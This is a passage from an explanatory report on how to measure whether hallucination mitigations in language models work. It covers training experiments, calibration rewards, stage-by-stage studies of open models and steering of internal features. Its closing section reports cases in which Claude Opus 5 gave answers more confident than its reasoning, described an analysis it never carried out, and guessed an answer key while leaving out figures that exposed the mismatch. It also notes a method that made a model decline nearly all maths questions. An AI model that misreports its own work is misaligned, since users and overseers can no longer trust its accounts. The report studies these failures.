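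However, the size of the effect is unknown. o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions even though it got three quarters of them wrong, so its training may have rewarded guessing. If so, OpenAI might have achieved much of the improvement just by no longer rewarding guesses, and any examples of good abstentions that it added might have contributed little. Another developer who copied only those examples could then see a much smaller improvement.

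Comparing successive released models cannot show which of several simultaneous changes caused a difference in hallucination rate, or whether two of them worked only in combination. More releases would not help much, because each new model brings another set of undisclosed changes. Isolating the effect of a mitigation requires training a comparison model from the same starting weights and leaving out only the mitigation.

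## Training experiments that add or remove a mitigation

Researchers can measure *H*₀, the rate without the mitigation, if they train the missing comparison model themselves. They train two copies of one model on the same questions, by the same method and for the same length of time, but include the mitigation in only one copy's training. They then give both copies the same test. (Two runs of identical training also differ a little, so several copies of each kind are better than one.)

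Some experiments only compare the trained copy with the starting model, which has the same weakness as comparing successive releases.

### New facts can damage old ones

In 2023, Tian and colleagues had a model write several long answers to each request, scored their accuracy automatically and trained the model to prefer the more accurate ones. This reduced errors in biographies and medical answers. R-Tuning, a method from the same year, teaches a model to express uncertainty about the training questions it gets wrong. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned a model on new facts, it hallucinated about facts it had known before.

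In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with a cleaner control. They asked models simple questions, such as the capital of a country, under several different prompts. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did, and dropped the rest. They then trained one copy of the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and another on only the known facts. The test used other facts that the model had known before training, so a wrong answer meant that training had damaged its knowledge.

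These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model:

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none offered | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| The same, with self-distillation | at least 93% | about 91% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |

Learning the new facts lowered the model's accuracy on old ones by 18 points. The copy that trained only on known facts kept nearly all of its knowledge, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

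The mitigation in this experiment, self-distillation, penalises the copy for moving its predictions too far from those of an earlier version of itself. With this penalty, the copy still learned almost all of the new facts but lost far fewer old ones. Changing only the attention layers, the parts of the model that move information between words, also protected old facts, but the copy then learned hardly any new ones.

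To find out why models forgot old facts, Kaplan and colleagues taught them invented facts about places. The models began to make mistakes about real cities when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones, and counts against the idea that the model runs out of room or picks up a general habit of guessing.

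The experiment doesn't test how such training affects answers about people absent from a model's training data, such as Michael Batkin, because it used only facts that the model had already learned.

Self-distillation also helped with more ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 instruction-following examples, the copy trained with self-distillation answered 85.2% of the held-out factual questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for the copy trained without it. The self-distilled copy's replies were also slightly better by a standard automated comparison.

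### Ordinary reinforcement learning and the loss of refusals

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt maths problems many times and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested whether this training changes how often a model responds that a problem can't be solved.

They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. For a second copy of each model, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by removing or blurring a necessary condition. One original problem asks how many words Julie needs for a 30 to 45 minute speech at 150 words a minute. Without the length or the speaking rate, the question has no answer.

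The reward was one point for solving an answerable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and zero for anything else. In ordinary training every problem has an answer, so this reward encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do.

| Model | Refused unanswerable maths: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | School maths accuracy: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
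|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the unanswerable problems before any of this training, 92% after ordinary training and 15% after training with the mitigation. The mitigation therefore reduced failures by 77 points relative to ordinary training. Comparing the mitigated copy with the starting model gives a reduction of only 55 points, because that comparison leaves out the 22-point increase that ordinary training would have caused.

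These figures probably overstate how much the models learned about spotting impossible problems. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a reply that pointed out the missing condition without giving that exact answer counted as a failure. Some of the gain may come from learning the required phrase.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the training data and found that about 13% of o3-mini's supposedly unanswerable problems did not qualify. Some of the lost accuracy may come from rewarding models for refusing problems they could have solved. On 40 harder competition problems, the three models other than Llama lost 7 to 10 points.

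### Separate rewards for wrong answers and abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to factual questions. Their reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scale as the AA-Omniscience net score. They trained a control copy with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

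The training method, called GRPO, samples several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Replies above the average become more likely and replies below it less likely. Suppose that a model gives three wrong answers to a question and abstains once:

- With the two-way reward, all four replies earn −1. None is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.
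- With the three-way reward, the average is −0.75. The abstention is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

If the model instead gives two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average three-way reward is 0.25. The abstention's reward is below that, so the model becomes less likely to abstain on this question. In general, the three-way reward encourages abstention on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

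Wei and colleagues trained their copies on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on that and three others. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answering from memory:

| Test | Two-way reward: right | Wrong | Three-way reward: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 42.8% | 57.2% | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| Natural Questions | 47.4% | 52.6% | 43.8% | 30.9% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% | 18.9% |
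| MuSiQue | 16.4% | 83.6% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| Average | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, the three-way reward lowered the rate of wrong answers by 43 points on average and the rate of right answers by about 6 points. The starting model's rate of wrong answers was 53.1%, so training for accuracy alone had raised it by 10 points. If a developer introduced the training and the three-way reward together, a comparison with the previous version would show a drop of only 33 points, which understates the mitigation's effect by about a quarter.

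The size of the effect depends on the reward for abstaining. In a version of the experiment where the models could read retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues tried three values:

| Reward for abstaining | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The result above suggests that developers can use this reward to set how cautious a model is, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL with different abstention rewards and found that the share of questions answered "barely moves". Differences in the data or in the use of retrieved documents may explain the conflict. Until it is resolved, it is safer to conclude that rewarding abstention reduces wrong answers than that developers can precisely control how often a model abstains.

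### Better judgement or better answers?

A model trained to abstain may make fewer mistakes because it has learned which questions to decline, or because the same training improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by comparing TruthRL with an external filter that estimates the starting model's confidence in each answer and withholds the least confident ones. They set the filter to release answers to the same share of questions as TruthRL answered, so neither method could look better just by answering less.

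The best of their first three filters uses semantic entropy. It has the model answer a question several times, groups answers with the same meaning and treats disagreement between the groups as a sign of doubt. Averaged over three models and three question sets, 84.6% of the answers this filter withheld were wrong. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model would have got 84.3% wrong, so TruthRL was no better than the filter at choosing what to decline. It still made fewer errors overall because it had corrected some of the starting model's wrong answers.

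Zhang and colleagues then trained a model only to answer correctly and added a filter. When the filter used the model's internal activity, the combination had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's at the same share of questions answered. The smaller lead over TruthRL is also less secure, because the combination did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

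Training a model to abstain can still be useful, because users of a released model usually get no confidence filter, and sampling several answers to every question takes a lot of compute. But a developer who rewards abstention and sees fewer errors can't assume that the model now judges its own knowledge better, unless a copy trained only for accuracy does worse even with a good confidence filter.

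*REIN* (2026) rewards a reasoning model for abstaining when none of its sampled attempts is correct, and also trains it to reflect before it answers. The paper's measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, and the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions on average. But those figures compare the trained models with their starting points, so they combine the effects of the abstention reward, the reflection and any general improvement from training.

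### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of teaching a model to abstain, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had it answer every question and state a confidence. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is:

*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second penalises the gap between the confidence and the result. Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

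- At a stated confidence of 1, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20.
- At a confidence of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36, so the average is 0.36.
- At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one also earns 0.

The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *q*, the highest average reward is *q*², which rises with *q*, so training also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

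Both terms are necessary. With only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. The form of the penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty, another common choice, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

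Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, from which they sometimes removed the evidence. They also tested the copies on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 is a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error |
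|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere, with little effect on accuracy. Damani and colleagues also told the copy trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty first, but this helped much less, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The copy trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

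A default hallucination rate might not reflect this improvement at all. The copy with the confidence reward still got about 38% of HotpotQA questions wrong, one percentage point more than the other copy. If every wrong answer counted, the two would score the same, or the better calibrated one would score slightly worse. Kim and colleagues prefer a definition of hallucination that excludes hesitant errors, and many of those wrong answers would not count under it. The practical benefit depends on whether the product shows users the model's confidence or hides answers below some confidence level.

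### Open models at each stage of training

A few developers publish a model's weights after each stage of training, so outsiders can see at which stage its behaviour changed. The best-studied example is Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the base version of Llama 3.1. Its post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on maths problems and on instructions that a program can check.

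*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested each version on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. The first two stages mostly made the model better at abstaining when it should. However, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing details, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. The reinforcement learning stage then reduced abstention overall. The 70-billion-weight version showed a similar pattern.

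They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although they were more accurate on maths and science. Their reasoning text often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. The grader agreed with people on only 88% of replies, so small differences on this test are unreliable, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

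In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same Tülu versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors. They called an answer confident if the model gave the answer's words an average probability of at least 95%.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
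| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold after post-training, which is the result Huang and colleagues emphasise. Confident right answers also nearly quadrupled, because post-training made the model more confident about everything. The last column, calculated from the other two, is a fairer measure, and it roughly tripled. The model's confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, much as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

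The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The tables in *The Alignment Paradox* conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered several other models' accuracy, so they can't show how the total number of errors changed.

In the first two stages, one study found that abstention mostly improved, while the other found that confident errors multiplied. These findings can both be true because the first study used questions that a model should decline, and the second asked for short answers to questions that have one. Both studies found that the final stage made matters worse, although nothing in its maths training was about facts.

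One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards the whole text when a model's final answer is right, so it also reinforces any false statements the model made while reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes this back and then answers the question correctly.

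Researchers tested six open models, including two from the Allen Institute's OLMo family. They collected false statements from rewarded answers, turned them into multiple-choice questions and checked how often later versions of each model picked the false option. That rate rose by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions the model never trained on. Retracting a statement made almost no difference to how well the model remembered it.

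The control is a set of statements from different questions, not a second copy of the model. Part of the gap could therefore come from training on the questions at all, rather than from rewarding the false statements. Choosing a false option from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted. The result shows one way reinforcement learning could add hallucinations, but not how many of them users would see.

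Open training data can also reveal mitigations that a default test would not. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 removed training prompts that mentioned a date cutoff because such prompts had made the model hallucinate a cutoff of its own. They used the filtered data for the 1B and 32B models and the unfiltered data for the 7B and 13B models. This is close to an experiment with and without a mitigation, but comparing the models would not isolate the effect of the filtering, because they also differ in size and the filtered data had a second change.

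### Other topics, languages and longer answers

Training a model to abstain on one set of factual questions also reduces its wrong answers on others. Training with the three-way reward on questions from CRAG lowered the rate of wrong answers on Natural Questions by only 22 percentage points, about half the reduction on CRAG itself. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, it lowered the rate by 68 points but also halved the number of right answers.

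The side effects on unrelated tasks depend heavily on the method. Wei and colleagues gave school maths problems to copies that had trained only on factual questions:

| Copy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The copy trained with R-Tuning had the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but only because it had learned to decline nearly everything. It would have ranked first on a default test that counted only wrong answers.

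Evidence in the other direction, from maths to facts, is harder to interpret. After training with unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% for the copy with ordinary training. But Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still answer ordinary factual questions, and a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have done just as well on the unanswerable ones.

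Confidence training on maths transferred less well to other subjects than confidence training on HotpotQA. Calibration error on other subjects was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the copy rewarded only for right answers. Damani and colleagues also tried using 500 examples to teach the model to analyse its uncertainty before reinforcement learning. This lowered the error to 0.18, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the starting model's 47.8%.

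Developers of deployed models face the same problem with other kinds of behaviour. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), which concerns misbehaviour in general rather than hallucination, Anthropic's researchers found that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

These experiments use English question sets, so they provide no evidence about other languages. A model may be able to state a fact in English but not in Swahili. If it was trained to abstain using only English questions, it might abstain too rarely or too often in Swahili.

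Long answers are also mostly untested. Tian and colleagues trained on biographies and medical answers, but the newer experiments reward a single short answer. A reward of zero for "I don't know" has no obvious equivalent for a biography when the model has high confidence about the person's career but low confidence about the birthplace. The model would need to leave out or qualify the birthplace, and a single reward for the whole biography does little to teach that.

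### From small open models to deployed ones

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, but some findings seem to hold across sizes. The stage-by-stage pattern in Tülu was similar at 8 and 70 billion weights, and every model that Atmakuru and Goyal tried memorised false statements. Rewarding only right answers will therefore probably encourage larger models to guess too.

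The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over, because it varies greatly even among small models. Replacing 10% of the maths problems with unanswerable ones raised refusals by 80 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 4 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The smaller model learned to refuse when the share was 30%, so testing only that model at 10% would have suggested that the mitigation hardly worked.

Stronger models also have less room to improve on the same questions. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered all but 21% of AA-Omniscience questions, so a version that knew the same facts but always guessed could be wrong on at most about 21%. The Llama copy with the two-way reward was wrong on 63% of its questions, so a mitigation could lower its rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, but Fable's rate could not fall that far.

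Deployed models go through many more stages of training, and a later stage can undo an earlier one, as the reinforcement learning in Tülu partly did. An experiment that adds a mitigation last and tests the model immediately therefore measures the mitigation under favourable conditions. The starting models also already had some mitigations. The "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama had been through their developers' post-training, so these experiments measure what a further mitigation adds.

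Developers could avoid most of these problems by running the experiment on their own models. Retraining a leading model from scratch without one mitigation would be very expensive, but they could repeat only the last stages of training or use a smaller model trained with the same recipe.

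## Interventions on a model's internal activity

A training experiment can show that a mitigation reduces hallucination without showing how it works. To find out how a model comes to decline a question, researchers examine its internal activity while it runs and then change part of that activity. If the model guesses at questions it used to decline once one internal signal is removed, the refusals depended on that signal. The altered model's hallucination rate isn't a default rate, but the experiment can help explain why an unmodified model hallucinates as often as it does.

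### Reading and steering a running model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds values to these numbers, and the model uses the final list to calculate probabilities for the next token. The activations differ for every prompt, even though the model's weights stay fixed after training.

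A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. One method is to average the activations over two sets of texts that differ in one respect and subtract one average from the other. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each list from a few directions in a very large collection:

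*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + ... + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a direction, each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current text, and *b* is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple α of a feature's direction *d* to the model's internal activity *x* as it runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. They can also remove the feature by subtracting the part of *x* that lies along *d*.

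A feature that is active whenever a model hallucinates is correlated with hallucination but may not cause it. Steering changes the feature to test whether the answer changes too. Any large change might disrupt the model, so a fair test also includes changes of the same size in random directions.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

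For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse. They ranked features by their worst score across the four categories, so one that worked only for athletes would rank low. The best features worked in all four. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

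They had found these features in the base model. They then tried them on the chat version, which Google had trained partly on examples that encourage refusals. The test was 100 questions about unknown names, and these were the results for the smaller model:

- When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost every time.
- When they strengthened the known-name feature, it refused slightly less often. Without steering, it declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but with steering it made up an answer.
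- When they edited the weights so that no layer could add anything along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

The third result is the most useful for understanding the mitigation learned in training, because the intervention removes something the model normally uses instead of adding something.

A direction from the base model controlled refusals in the chat model, even though nobody had trained the base model to refuse. The simplest explanation is that pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names and post-training connected refusals to it. If so, how well the mitigation works depends partly on how closely that signal matches what the model can recall. Post-training may also have created new mechanisms, which a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model could easily miss.

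Strengthening the unknown-name feature triggered refusals and also made later parts of the model, including those that retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. A steered model may therefore fail to recall a fact that the unmodified model would have recalled correctly. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects on refusals in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

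Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". The weights were the same in both cases, so the trained refusal depended on the chat format.

The researchers traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be on by default in a chat, because features that respond to almost any user message activate them. An unfamiliar name activates them more strongly, and the "known answer" features suppress them when a name is familiar.

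The researchers induced the chess answer by switching on the "known answer" features. When they suppressed these features during a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

The mechanism may also explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for the Karpathy question, apparently because his name was familiar. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline that question too.

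This fits Fan and colleagues' suggestion that obscure real titles are just familiar enough to prompt a guess. But Karpathy is only one example, and he is well known.

If the explanation is right, a developer could reduce such errors by making the refusal harder to suppress, but the model would then probably decline more questions it could answer. It would be better to make the "known answer" features respond to the particular fact, not just the name.

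Switching on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to steer the features at strengths well above their normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A vector for making things up

In 2025, Chen and colleagues extracted "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, including a tendency to hallucinate. To find the hallucination vector, they had a model answer questions under instructions to make up facts and again under instructions not to, then subtracted the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first.

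Adding this vector made small open models hallucinate more. Subtracting it from copies that fine-tuning had made less truthful reduced their hallucinations, but strong subtraction also lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards had fewer side effects. The idea is that if steering already supplies the unwanted trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

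That last method trains the mitigation into the model, so the benefit remains after the steering stops. But the vector comes from answers that the model was instructed to fabricate. When a model mixes up two people without such an instruction, its internal state may be different, and the vector might not affect that kind of error.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

A neuron is one of the small computing units inside a layer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model many trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict which answers were false from as few neurons as possible. It typically needed fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons.

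They compared these "H-Neurons" with an equal number of randomly chosen ones. The percentages show how often each classifier was right, on trivia questions and on questions about invented things:

| Model | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Invented: H-Neurons | Invented: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
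| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The H-Neurons carry information about hallucination, although in Llama 3.1 8B they predicted it less well than random neurons did on questions about invented things. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, and instruction training had changed these neurons less than most. As with the features for unknown names, much of the signal seems to come from pretraining.

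Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading text, gave up a correct answer when a user objected, or complied with harmful requests. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that compromises truth or safety.

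The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only two or three points. The researchers found that simply suppressing the neurons was not enough for effective control. They chose the neurons partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with those neurons switched off, so a small drop in accuracy on that test would be unsurprising.

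Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version. They could again predict hallucinations from a handful of neurons. The table shows what happened to accuracy when they altered those neurons:

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
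| H-Neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-Neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons instead | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues interpret the accuracy drops of 2.4 points on trivia and 0.9 on biomedical questions as effects that altering random neurons does not reproduce. I don't find this convincing. Their significance test compares the model with neurons switched off to the unchanged model, not to the random control. Altering random neurons lowered trivia accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the supposed effect, and raised biomedical accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop there.

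Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this question because the grader counts refusals as incorrect. If switching off the neurons made the model decline more often, its accuracy would fall even as it hallucinated less. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether the model hallucinated less.

There is also little reason to think that the H-Neurons are the unique source of hallucination, although they are useful for detecting it. Cavus and colleagues found 22 H-Neurons in Gemma across three question sets, and the activity of 19 of them closely tracked that of at least one neuron that was not an H-Neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier that must use few of them picks one more or less arbitrarily, and a slightly different sample of questions can lead it to pick another. No H-Neuron was found in all three question sets.

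### What interventions cost

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing hallucination without changing a model's weights. The methods it covers include steering, web search and checks on finished answers. The review contains no new experiments, but it collects figures that show how a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another.

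Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method, adds a direction for truthfulness to a model's internal activity at selected points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.16 to 2.41. In nats, the usual unit, that is equivalent to choosing among about eleven equally likely tokens instead of about nine.

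A second method, DoLa, alters word selection. It compares the model's predictions at an earlier layer with those at the last layer and favours words that have become more likely in between. Huang gives the shares of LLaMA-33B's answers on TruthfulQA that were true, informative, and both, and the following breakdown comes from those:

| Answer | Unchanged model | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
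| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

The combined score rose by 17 points, and so did the number of useful answers. The share of false answers also rose, by 6 points, so DoLa increased hallucination by this report's measure. TruthfulQA counts an abstention as true but uninformative, so DoLa seems to have made the model much more willing to answer.

A net change in accuracy can also hide damage. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. One intervention corrects 60 errors and spoils 10 right answers, while another corrects 150 and spoils 100. Both raise accuracy by five points, but the second makes one in seven right answers wrong. Huang recommends reporting both the share of errors corrected and the share of right answers spoiled.

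### Why a rate under steering is not a default rate

The hallucination rate of a steered model depends on which direction the researchers chose, where they added it and how strongly. One kind of steering brought the small Gemma chat model's refusal rate on questions about unknown names to nearly 100%, and another sharply reduced it. The model Google released was unchanged, so these rates don't describe what its users would see.

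An intervened variant can't reliably replace the missing comparison model, the one trained without the mitigation, because its hallucination rate could be above or below *H*₀. For example, researchers might remove the unknown-name feature and find that the model begins to guess. But that feature apparently came from pretraining, so a model trained without the mitigation would have it too. Removing it could also damage recall or leave other trained-in mitigations in place.

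Intervening on a model's internal activity can rule out some explanations of its default hallucination rate. When a model abstains, it may be responding to an unfamiliar name, to the topic or to a prompt that invites it to abstain. If removing the internal feature that represents unfamiliar names makes the model guess on the same questions with the same prompt, its refusals depended at least partly on that feature. This is better evidence of a working mechanism than a low default rate alone, but it doesn't show how large the mitigation's effect is.

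One objection is that steering puts a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as long as the activations they changed. If such a direction is perpendicular to the original activations, the result is about 2.2 times as long as the original and points mostly along the added direction. A refusal in that state might be a side effect of the disruption. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong scaling had such effects in their models, because compliance sometimes dipped as the scaling factor rose.

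The objection is serious for any claim based only on a large intervention. It is weaker when removing a feature has the opposite effect to adding it, random directions of the same size have little effect, and the feature's natural activity already differs between questions the model declines and questions it answers. The evidence on unknown names in Gemma and on "known answer" features in Haiku includes changes in both directions and natural differences in activity. The evidence that H-Neurons affect accuracy fails the comparison with random neurons.

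Researchers may also have mislabelled a feature. A "known answer" feature might instead respond to fame, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted names imperfectly, because a model can guess a fact about someone it has no information on. Mislabelling weakens the explanation of a result more than the result itself, since removing the unknown-name feature reduced refusals whatever that feature represents.

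A feature found on one kind of task may not work on another. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) compared internal activity during true and false output in several open models. The two kinds of activity were easier to tell apart on short factual questions, and often overlapped in summaries and in questions about common misconceptions. An intervention that explains why a model declines trivia questions may therefore explain little about its unfaithful summaries. For the same reason, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a mitigation doesn't exist.

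### Unsure answers in Claude Opus 5

A model's internal activity can also contain a sign of doubt that its answer doesn't express. In Gemma's 2-billion-parameter chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active in text about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They tested it on questions the model answered rather than declined. Given one question the model went on to answer correctly and one it went on to answer incorrectly, the feature's activity identified the incorrect one about 73% of the time.

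In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a more visible version of this gap. It found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The main evidence was the model's written reasoning, which users may not see, and involved no steering.

An automated system based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. Claude models then read about 400 episodes in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The clearest problem, mostly in mathematics, was that final answers were more confident than the reasoning supported.

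In one episode, the model had to say which pattern of diagonals would result from folding a flat shape into a cube. In its reasoning, it called this a "classic problem", guessed that the answer was usually B, and settled on B without working it out. It then described to the user an analysis of how the diagonals meet at the edges, which it had not carried out. More rarely, the model settled on one answer in its reasoning and gave the user another. In one such episode, it repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 but gave 0.82 in its reply.

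Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found similar behaviour outside training. On a multiple-choice accounting question, Opus 5 calculated 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed which option the answer key would mark correct, answered about 3,600 and left out the figures that would have exposed the mismatch. Less than 0.01% of the monitored responses were this misleading about how the model had reached its answer.

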